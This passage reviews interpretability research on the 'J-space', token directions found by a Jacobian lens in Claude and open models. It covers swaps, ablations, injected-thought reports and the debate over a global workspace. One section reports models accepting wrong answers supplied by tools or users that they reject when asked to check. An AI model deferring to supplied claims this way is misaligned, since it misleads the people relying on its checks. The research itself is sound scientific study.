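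*JLence* repeated the country swap on smaller models. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Mandarin for the language, Asia for the continent and the renminbi for the currency. As a control, the developer applied the same edit to a question about Germany, where the answer should have stayed Berlin. Qwen2.5 7B still answered Berlin, and the probability of Beijing was only about 0.5%. But in Gemma the probability of Beijing rose to 72%, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the probability of Berlin fell from 48% to 0.8%.

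The edit in those two models is better described as replacing a European country with China, so its success on questions about France doesn't show that the direction is specific to France. Some of the spillover may come from edits that are too strong. According to Neuronpedia's *jacobian-lens* page, swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and need to be applied at fewer layers.

### Does the direction already contain the answer?

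In the spider example, the vector for "ant" might overlap with the vector for "6". The swap would then push the model towards 6 directly, without any later step that looks up the number of legs. A swap from France to China might also change the model's answer for the capital because the vectors for "China" and "Beijing" overlap.

Nanda raises a related objection based on a shared direction, which he calls "Frenchness". Suppose that the vector for "France" is Frenchness plus a direction for countries, and the vector for "Paris" is Frenchness plus a direction for capitals. Write $f$ for Frenchness, $g$ for the Chinese equivalent, $n$ for the country direction and $p$ for the capital direction. Then

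$$v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}} = (g + n) - (f + n) = g - f$$

$$v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}} = (g + p) - (f + p) = g - f$$

Swapping the countries and swapping the capitals would push the activation in exactly the same direction. The model could compute in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, then add the two together, without reasoning from champagne to France to Paris.

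Both explanations imply that swapping the intermediate concept works at the same depths as swapping the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 by applying each swap at different layers, using questions where the swap had succeeded. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In those earlier layers, the model seems to have "spider" available but not yet the number 8.

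Nanda considers this good evidence against both explanations. In the workspace layers, swapping "France" worked significantly better than swapping "Paris", which should never happen if "France" worked only because it resembled "Paris". But the result is a median, so it doesn't rule out shared directions for some questions.

Nanda's own results on Qwen3.6-27B show that the objection can't be dismissed for other models. His team measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. Swapping the intermediate concept in multi-hop questions had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, which may be linearly related. The country results on Claude deserve some caution for the same reason. Swaps worked best for countries, but a shared direction is also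 most plausible there, because a country's name, capital and language are closely associated.

An arithmetic test avoids such associations. Gurnee and colleagues returned to the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with its intermediate results of 21 and 42, this time on Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both swaps used the vector for 63, so an answer hidden in that vector couldn't explain both results. The J-lens also showed "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

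Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside the J-space. The swaps are therefore evidence that the model uses token directions for some steps of this calculation, but not for all of them.

Nanda finds the interventions on intermediate concepts convincing overall. He sees no good alternative explanation for the choice game or the change from "coming fight" to "morning light". But his team couldn't replicate the poetry or arithmetic results on Qwen.

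### The J-space component and the remainder

A successful swap shows that changing the activation along two vectors is enough, on one prompt, to change the answer in the way the new concept implies. The model may still store the concept along different vectors. For example, if the direction the model uses for "ant" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the J-lens vector, adding the J-lens vector also moves the activation along the model's direction. Other directions might also carry the concept and work just as well in a swap.

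A failed swap is even harder to interpret, because the model may not use the concept or the lens may have found the wrong direction for it. Nanda expects errors in the directions to matter more for interventions than for readouts. Removing an imprecise vector leaves part of the concept behind, and steering harder to compensate also amplifies the error.

To test whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues needed directions that didn't come from the lens. They used their probes, built from average activations, for intermediate concepts such as China, and split each probe into its J-space component and a remainder.

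On 90 two-hop questions, swapping only the J-space components changed the top answer to the expected one in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for swapping the original J-lens vectors. Swapping only the remainders, which held most of the variance, did so in 28%.

The remainder could have worked indirectly. If it contains enough information to identify France, later layers might use it to add "France" to the J-space, where the rest of the computation uses it. To block this, the researchers held the original concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an unedited run, both for the token that names the concept and for every token in the probe's J-space component. The remainder's success rate then fell from 28% to 6%.

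This is the strongest evidence that the model uses the J-space to reason with intermediate concepts. But holding the J-space coordinates fixed both blocks a route through the J-space and keeps the original concept, such as China, active there while the remainder represents France. The drop to 6% therefore shows that the remainder rarely overrides a conflicting J-space, but it doesn't show that the remainder contributes nothing when the two agree.

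### Reporting a thought

The researchers ran similar tests on concepts that the model names in its answer. They asked Claude to think of something from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to answer "Soccer", swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Across the categories, they chose replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers. Swaps along J-lens vectors moved the replacement into the top five answers in 88% of trials.

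They then repeated the swaps with their concept vectors, which also come from activations rather than the lens. Swapping the J-space components of these vectors succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders succeeded in 5%. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate for swapping the remainders fell to zero.

A further experiment tested whether the model can report a concept that it isn't about to say. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They began Claude's reply with a claim to have noticed something and let the model name it. When nothing had been implanted, the most likely word was "elephant", which the J-lens also showed at a comma in the user's message.

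Injecting the J-lens vector for "lightning" into the activations for the user's message changed the model's report to lightning. The vector didn't make the model say "lightning" earlier in the reply, so it wasn't just making the word more likely throughout. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials.

| Test | J-lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder with J-space held fixed |
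|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop answer changes as expected | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |
| Replacement enters top five answers | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Model reports injected concept | Most trials | Nearly as often | Few trials | Almost never |

The reporting results are less surprising than the two-hop results because J-lens vectors are, by definition, the directions that make the model more likely to say particular words. In the two-hop test, the swapped vector represents "China" or "France", but the model has to output a different word.

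The scaling of the vectors may also favour the J-space component in the reporting tests. The researchers made every change the same size so that they could compare the component with the remainder. The component holds only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is almost as long as the whole. Scaling both to the same length therefore magnifies the component nearly four times as much as the remainder. The 59% and 5% measure the effects of equally large changes, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

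The injection experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers tested a range of strengths and compared each type of vector at its most effective strength. The remainder produced few reports even at several times that strength, so low strength alone doesn't explain its failure. But this doesn't establish that the component would be enough to produce reports at its natural size. Scaling matters less for the two-hop swaps, because lengthening both vectors by the same factor leaves a coordinate swap unchanged.

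All of these comparisons between the J-space component and the remainder come from Anthropic's experiments on Claude. Nanda's team repeated the basic reporting experiment on Qwen3.6-27B and found a weak but positive effect from swapping J-lens vectors. They don't report separate results for the two.

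## What does the reconstruction leave out?

When a language model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the length of the current line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this well enough to break lines in roughly the right places. But when Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to eleven such passages, they found almost no numbers in the readouts while the model was just continuing the text.

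Numbers appeared in the readout once a question called for them. When the model was asked for the length of a line in one passage, it answered "46", and numbers were among the top three readout words at twenty positions. When it was asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but didn't move the line breaks.

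The failed swap adds little evidence, because the readouts for line breaking contained hardly any numbers to swap. The better evidence is that the model broke lines correctly without any count in the readout. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that earlier research had found that language models track the number of characters in a line.

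The word for a concept can be missing from a readout even when the model represents the concept and uses it. During line breaking, for example, the model has the count and uses it, but the count is absent from the readout. To show that a concept is absent from the model, you would have to search the whole activation, including the remainder, which holds most of the variance. To show that the model doesn't use the concept, you would have to change its representation and find that the behaviour stays the same.

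### Two routes for one fact

A word can also appear in the readout when the task doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight prose passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then swapped the J-lens vector for that language with another language's, at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, the swap to French had these effects:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
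|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence was inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often for every kind of task, so the readouts didn't show which tasks depended on it. *J-Space* interprets this to mean that the model has two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only the route used for report and reasoning.

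However, the swap covered only the question tokens. The passage's tokens kept their original activations, so attention could still carry the information that the text was in Spanish from them to the continuation. The experiment therefore shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the language direction at the question tokens. Showing that it doesn't use the J-space at all would require a swap at every position.

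Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic and the others flexible. They suggest that a task in a language model could be defined as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

The model's task influences which words enter the J-space. In one test, a passage stopped just before an adjective. When the model had to predict the next word, it produced "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readouts. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The same pattern held for verb tense, British spelling and several other properties. The model's next word always fitted the property, whether or not the property's name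 appeared. No one yet knows what causes a property's name to enter the J-space.

### Imagined Python and real Python

An instruction might change how the model represents a text as a whole, or it might only add words to the J-space. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was written in Python. They measured how strongly "python" appeared in the readout and compared this with a probe for real Python code.

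The probe is the average activation on real Python minus the average on code in the other language, with its J-space component removed so that it measures only what lies outside J-space. Probes for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation were built the same way, with 24 texts for each property.

The instruction typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations, but moved the probe by no more than about one. Texts that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, past-tense sentences raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the readout.

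The result for imagined properties has two weaknesses. First, the probe is a single direction fitted to real examples, so it would miss an imagined Python that the model represents along another direction in the remainder. Second, the instruction contains the word "Python". In related experiments, mentioning a concept made it appear in the readout almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the mention may explain much of the increase. The past-tense result avoids both problems and is good evidence that the model can represent a property without its name appearing in the readout.

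### Removing the ten strongest words

The experiments so far each concern one property. To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues ablated its strongest contents and measured Sonnet 4.5's performance on fourteen tasks. At each token position, across a band of layers, they removed the activation's projection onto the ten most active J-lens vectors. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

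The ablation excluded any token that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens in an unedited run. Otherwise, it could stop the model from outputting an answer it had already computed, which would look like a failure of reasoning. Wang and Reid measured this effect by removing the direction for the answer itself. Qwen3.6-27B kept 53% of its correct answers, Ouro kept 19% and Huginn kept none. Removing an unrelated word's direction left every answer correct.

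| Result on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Near normal, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), odd one out, copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation | Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, open trivia questions (TriviaQA), multi-hop questions, translation, sonnets |
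| Much more robust with written reasoning than without | School maths problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

Heavy ablation of J-space contents reduced accuracy on multi-hop questions from near perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, it changed the model's predictions much less. Where predictions did change, the right word often depended on an unstated inference about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse, classify and extract text without these contents, but has trouble generating text that depends on what it has inferred.

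The tasks on which performance collapsed require the model to produce something new, while in the others it chooses a label or finds its answer in the prompt. This difference could also explain some of the results. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but performance collapsed only on TriviaQA, which offers no answers to choose from.

Excluding likely outputs from the ablation doesn't remove this problem, because it protects only words the model might output next. In a translation or a sonnet, the ablation can still remove words planned for the end of the line. It can also affect an exempt word by removing a near-duplicate. If "Paris" is exempt but "paris" is not, and their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing the projection onto "paris" also removes 81% of the squared length of the "Paris" vector. The swaps on multi-hop questions remain better evidence about reasoning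 than the ablation.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the maths result by saying that written reasoning puts intermediate results on the page, so the model can read them back and doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. This is plausible, but the exclusion of likely next tokens from the ablation probably contributes too. When the model is about to write an intermediate result such as "42", that number is a likely next token, so the ablation leaves it in place. If the model has to answer directly instead, it never writes the 42, and the ablation can remove it.

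Even if a model can still perform a task after the ablation, the task may normally use the J-space. The ablation removes only ten of the roughly 25 vectors that are typically active and, as Nanda expects, may remove only part of each concept.

Independent evidence on broad ablation is limited. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions together from Qwen3.6-27B, the model still answered correctly 64% of the questions it had got right before, compared with 97% in a control. The effect is clear but much smaller than in Sonnet 4.5, which failed almost completely on multi-hop questions after ablation, though the prompts differed as well as the models. Nanda's replication on the same Qwen model didn't include the fourteen-task ablation, the language swap or the line-length test.

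### A decision made in the remainder

In Anthropic's two-hop experiments, the remainder rarely changed an answer unless it could act through the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a case where the remainder produces the whole effect. The paper studies how models respond when a tool, a user or another model supplies an answer, for example when a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 instead of 127.

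Models often accepted wrong answers that they rejected when asked to check them. On one set of logic problems, this happened 93% to 100% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the J-space component did not change the model's acceptance of a supplied answer, while swapping only the remainder reproduced the full effect. The same was true in a Qwen model.

They could also read from Llama's activations whether the model judged the supplied answer valid. Steering along that direction had almost no effect on Llama's decision, so the verdict was present in the model but had little influence on this decision. Steering along the corresponding direction in Gemma did affect its decision.

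A poor set of token directions could produce a similar result, because whatever the lens misses ends up in the remainder. This is a particular concern for Llama 3.1 8B, where the J-lens hardly ever found the unstated country in Ni and Zou's study. The Qwen result makes this explanation less likely. If it holds up, the J-space's role in two-hop questions doesn't extend to every decision a model makes.

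### Features inside and outside the J-space

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be used to list what the remainder contains. For each SAE feature, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the feature's direction and measured the excess kurtosis of the resulting token scores. This statistic is about zero for a bell curve and high when a few scores stand far apart from the rest. For example, if 99 tokens score 0 and one scores 1, the excess kurtosis is about 95. A high value means the feature points strongly towards a few tokens.

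One feature with a high value, 20.9, responded to numerical limits in phrases such as "strictly positive", and its top readout words were forms of "limit" in several languages. Three features with values of 0.5 or less had top readout words unrelated to what they responded to: the loop variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headers in academic papers.

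A feature that just makes the model say "limit" next can have high kurtosis without representing an abstract concept. The researchers therefore excluded features whose top words often matched the actual next token. The remaining features above the kurtosis threshold peaked at about 15% of the SAE's features. Most features outside the J-space seemed to handle syntax and bookkeeping.

The 15% is a share of the entries in an SAE's dictionary, and it depends on where the researchers set the threshold. It shouldn't be read as the share of the model's knowledge that the model can put into words. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, split features and instability between training runs as known problems with SAEs. If an SAE splits one feature outside the J-space into fifty, the share of features outside the J-space goes up although the model hasn't changed. Gurnee and colleagues add that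 a single feature may mix content from inside and outside the J-space.

The test also depends on the vocabulary. A feature for an abstract idea that has no single-token name could spread its scores over many words and be counted as outside the J-space, so the exact percentage is unreliable. The broader finding that much bookkeeping lies outside the J-space is more reliable, because the line-length experiment supports it without using an SAE.

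### Who did what to whom

Even when the right words appear, the readout doesn't show how they are related. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts in different roles. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the J-space as a flat collection of concepts, and they leave open whether the model adds structure that the lens misses.

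*A Bag of Concepts?* tested whether the J-space component encodes who did what to whom, using Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. The test sentences varied who acted, who was acted upon and which of them came first, so that the roles couldn't be inferred from word order. A linear classifier identified the roles almost perfectly from the full activation in all three models. It did worse with the J-space component than with a random subspace of the same size.

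A random subspace can do well here because it captures a little of any information spread widely through the activation. It also keeps the same coordinates for every sentence, whereas the J-space component uses a new selection of words for each sentence, which makes the component harder for a linear classifier to read. The study added nonlinear classifiers to detect information that linear ones might miss.

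In the ablation tests, removing the ten most active lens directions damaged role assignment in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B more than a random control did, but caused no specific damage in the other two models. Steering along directions for roles changed what two of the models reported about who did what, but it didn't change how the models assigned the roles any more than steering along control directions did.

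These J-spaces also contained a lot of tokenizer noise, so a better lens might recover more. For now, a readout containing "doctor", "nurse" and "treated" doesn't show who treated whom, even though the model represents this.

### Results without the working

Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and counts the J-lens among those that find variables. The J-lens can show that 21 comes before 42 in a calculation, but not how the model added 4 and 17.

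Gurnee and colleagues tried to recover more of the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by connecting sparse reconstructions into a graph. The nodes were J-lens vectors, plus one node at each layer and position for the remainder, the part of the activation that the reconstruction left out. They used gradients between neighbouring layers to measure the strength of the connections. Most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder nodes.

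The node for 21 appeared with its value already calculated. It received some input from "seventeen" and from the remainder at the token 17, but none from the 4. The 2 had no node, and no single token means "add 7". The graph also grouped 26, 29 and the fragment "twent" with 21. Gradient pursuit can select similar but incorrect tokens like these while a concept is still forming, so not every word in a reconstruction is a separate step in the calculation.

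Asking the model to explain itself may not reveal what the reconstruction leaves out. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it added them. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limitation, but say there isn't enough evidence yet.

Nanda's team found a possible exception in Qwen3.6-27B, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, and steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns. They may represent a procedure the model is about to run, but the results are preliminary, and the tokens could instead indicate confusion.

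### Unreadable positions and silent layers

At some positions in the workspace layers, the top readout words make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens, and they don't know whether it comes from noise in the averaged Jacobian, concepts without single-token names, or content that people fail to recognise. An unreadable list therefore isn't evidence that the model represents nothing specific there.

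In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all readouts are like this. Either these layers don't yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or they contain them in a form the J-lens can't translate. The J-lens vectors in these layers occupy only a small part of the available space, so the vectors for different words are hard to tell apart. This could be a failure of averaging or a result of what early layers do.

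Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of two country names' embeddings. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about 38% of depth, where readable J-lens content begins, the activation stayed close to the one for either country and switched abruptly between them.

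This suggests that the boundary is a real feature of the model. It doesn't show that the earlier layers lack concepts, since a smooth mixture of two countries still contains information about both. When the input was a single country, its name appeared in the readout after only a few layers, so the lens can read some information from those layers, although that name was also the input word.

Other evidence suggests that the J-lens's failure to show concepts in early layers is at least partly a limitation of the lens. On open models, the nonlinear iLens generally found concepts in earlier layers than the J-lens, though it may have computed some of them itself. Training a probe for an intermediate concept on early-layer activations would test more directly whether the concept is present there. Changing the activations along the probe's direction could then show whether later layers use the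 concept.

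## Do the token directions form a shared workspace?

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how information becomes conscious in the brain. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on networks of neurons. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processors, such as those for vision or movement, which run in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds little at once, so contents compete to enter it. When one enters, the activity that represents it suddenly grows and spreads, which researchers call ignition.

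Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar functional role in Claude. They base this partly on the swap and ablation experiments, in which Claude reported and reasoned with the J-space's contents while much routine processing continued without them. They also say the J-space is structured like a workspace, since it operates in a middle band of layers, holds few ideas at a time, and has an unusually strong influence on the rest of the network. Their claim concerns access consciousness, which philosophers define as the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

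### A band of middle layers

To locate the workspace, the researchers first compared J-lens vectors between layers using centred kernel alignment, which is high when pairs of words that have similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at the other. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers formed three blocks by this measure: the first third, a long middle and a short final block. Four other statistics changed near the boundaries between these blocks.

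| Statistic | First third | About 38% to 92% of depth | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the readout contains the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the readout's scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How long a top word persists across positions | Near chance | Longest | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Most | Higher still |

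The researchers call the three blocks sensory, workspace and motor. In the motor layers, the J-lens vectors mainly drive the next word.

The edges are probably less sharp than they look, because the researchers measured only 25 layers, and in some models the change was more gradual. Nanda's team found a messier pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, where the middle layers seemed to form two or three overlapping bands. All these statistics also come from the lens, which may be unable to read the early layers.

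### Amplification by later layers

A workspace should influence many other parts of the system. To test this, the researchers passed single directions through the next layer's MLP block and measured the size of the output. For a direction $v$ of length 1 at layer $\ell$, the gain is

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\|}{\text{median}_r\,\|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r)\|}$$

where $r$ ranges over random directions of length 1. J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1 in early layers and about 10 in the workspace layers. The directions that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream had a gain of about 1 throughout.

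J-lens vectors also connect to many MLP neurons. For each neuron, the researchers searched for the closest match to its weights in a pool that was half J-lens vectors and half the weights of neurons in adjacent layers. By chance, half of the matches would be J-lens vectors, but the share was about 15% before the workspace layers and 60% to 65% within them.

Some of this amplification follows from how the lens works. A J-lens vector is an average gradient through all the later layers, so it tends to point in a direction that those layers amplify more than a random one. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, make a similar point in a commentary that Anthropic invited. They say we should expect the lens to find directions with large internal effects, even if those effects have little else in common.

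The coherence theory of Ostrow and colleagues supports this caution, because it implies that averaging favours directions with strong and consistent effects. They argue that many of Anthropic's findings follow from this, and they take no position on whether the lens has found a workspace. A gain of 10 is therefore weaker evidence for a workspace than it would be if the directions had been chosen without gradients.

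Gurnee and colleagues also measured the gain of SAE features, whose directions come from reconstructing activations rather than from gradients. Features that the J-lens maps to only a few words had the highest gain, while the half with the most diffuse readouts had a gain near 1. This is some evidence for a shared workspace, but it still depends on the J-lens, which was used to sort the features. In the early workspace layers, the top features had an even higher gain than the J-lens vectors, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens captures only part of the workspace.

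### Heads that carry words between positions

Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and each head's matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes at the new position. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and faithfully. They measured strength by comparing the length of $W_{OV}v$, where $v$ is a J-lens vector, with the length when $v$ is a random direction. They measured faithfulness by checking, for example, whether the copied vector for "France" was still closer to the original "France" vector than to other words' vectors.

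They selected the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers on these two measures combined, and called them broadcast heads. As a control, they rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which preserves the angles between them, and selected the best heads for the rotated set. The control heads scored clearly lower on both measures, so the geometry of the J-lens vectors alone doesn't explain the result.

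The researchers then compared the effects of switching off the broadcast heads with the effects of switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 readout words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the model's top next token changes | 5% | 2% |
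| Rate of reporting an injected concept, normally 0.54 | 0.09 | Slightly above normal |

The drop in reports is the most informative result, because it measures the model's output rather than the lens readout. The researchers inject the concept in the user's message, and the broadcast heads seem to carry most of the signal from there to the reply, where the model names the concept. However, the researchers chose these heads for their ability to copy J-lens vectors, so the result doesn't show that the heads are equally important for concepts stored in other directions.

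Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence from the heads inconclusive because the scores are averages over many vectors, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space or copy it imperfectly. They would find the evidence more convincing if it showed that individual heads carried most of the J-space accurately.

### Six words or one category

Sparse reconstructions of an activation typically contain about 25 J-lens vectors, but several vectors can belong to one idea. To estimate how many separate ideas fit at once, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer.

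When the listed words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. Only one or two were present at any single layer, so the total of about six depends on different layers holding different words.

By contrast, within the first few words of a list of animals, nearly all 80 animals were present, including those that Claude hadn't read yet. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category, and that the lens displayed it as many animal words. Prediction probably contributes too, because the J-lens shows words that the model might say later, and any other animal is a likely continuation of the list. When the list switched from animals to colours, the colours replaced most of the animals after a single word.

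In an invited commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 concepts seemed too many for a workspace, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The list results partly answer this objection. But Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens misses concepts without a single-token name, so the true capacity could be higher. A word that leaves the readout also remains available, because attention can still retrieve it from the position where the model read it.

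A workspace with limited capacity should also make it hard to do two things at once. The researchers asked Claude to concentrate on a pair of topics while copying a sentence. Citrus fruits and farm animals appeared together about as often as they would by chance, but citrus fruits and the answer to 3² − 2 rarely appeared together. At tokens where one of them was in the lens's top ten, the other was there 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control based on separate prompts. The answer also reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the arithmetic was the only task. This interference is mild, and all the measurements come from the lens.

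### Evidence that does not use the lens

The best evidence that doesn't depend on the lens is the experiment with mixtures of two country names, in which activations switched abruptly between the countries from about 38% of depth. Gurnee and colleagues used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At each layer they measured how far the activation for a mixture, $h$, had moved from the activation for country B, $h_B$, towards the one for country A, $h_A$:

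$$s = \frac{(h-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\|h_A-h_B\|^2}$$

The share $s$ is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A.

For the most ambiguous mixture, an average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation was halfway between the two countries, or that half had settled on one country and half on the other, so the researchers looked at individual sentences. Most shares were near 0.5 in early layers but near 0 or 1 in the middle of the workspace layers. By then, the model had settled on one country in most sentences, though not always the same one. Dehaene and Naccache had called for this kind of test because human brain responses to a barely perceptible stimulus split in the same way.

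These results are better evidence for a boundary between layers than for a workspace. A network that sorts inputs into categories could switch just as sharply without sharing the result widely. When the researchers used the lens to separate the J-space component from the remainder, both switched. The J-space component did so slightly more sharply and at an earlier layer, but both had split into two groups by the middle of the workspace layers. Most of the sharpening happened between about 21% and 42% of depth, so it began well before the workspace layers.

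The model's weights alone provide a smaller piece of evidence. Where the workspace layers begin, attention heads differ more than usual in how strongly they respond to the directions that MLP neurons write. The effect is moderate and soon disappears in later layers. It supports the boundary's location but doesn't show what the layers after the boundary do.

### Holding a thought on request

People can deliberately keep one thing in mind while doing another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the readout at several layers. Words such as "thinking", "imagery" and "focused" also appeared. In the final layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly".

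Such readouts could just echo the instruction, so the researchers varied its wording. The concept almost never appeared when the instruction didn't mention it. Only mentioning the concept had nearly the same effect as asking Claude to concentrate on it. When Claude was told not to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as when it was only mentioned, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

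The best evidence of control came from telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant to the task. On every Claude model tested, the concept then appeared much less often than after a mere mention, even though the prompt still named it. So instructions can reduce what enters the J-space, but the effect depends heavily on the wording. Nanda was surprised that this worked at all, and reports moderate success in repeating the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B.

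### Descriptions of experience

Language models sometimes describe having experiences. To test whether these descriptions depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, in layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth. Claude still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style. Opus 4.6 graded the responses for experiential language, and the scores fell sharply for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 itself. Other changes of the same size left the scores near normal. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, the text became incoherent before its style changed.

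Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the top ten readout words in 58% of position-layer pairs, and "feeling" in 17%. Removing these directions could make the writing less experiential by making the model less likely to use such words and related ones, whether or not the descriptions reflected anything inside the model.

A further test makes it harder to treat the result as evidence about Claude's own experience. When Claude described another person's experience, such as opening a letter from someone who had been silent for years, the ablation had the same effect. The descriptions stayed detailed but read like logs of events. The researchers conclude that the J-space supports rich descriptions of experience, whoever they are about.

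Consciousness researchers disagree about what these results imply. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. They think that once science has explained how conscious information is processed, no separate question about subjective experience will remain. But they still see large differences between Claude and people, including that Claude has no body and no lasting memories of events. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that mechanistic interpretability has found in language models, but remain very uncertain about subjective experience. Nanda says the paper didn't change his mind much on the question.

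The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. He argues that none of the paper's controls solve this problem, because the problem lies in the method behind every experiment. His objection is strong against using the lens to detect consciousness, since the lens selects for what a model can put into words. It is weaker against the functional claims, which could have turned out false. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" might not have changed the number of legs the model gave, and swaps of number words did fail.

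### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that people can confuse when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control which representations enter it and what effects they have. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure described by global workspace theory, including specialised modules that all receive the same information.

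They find strong support for the first claim. Nanda also accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate variables and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. He doesn't offer a strong opinion on comparing this memory to a global workspace, and he isn't convinced by every detail about the J-space's structure.

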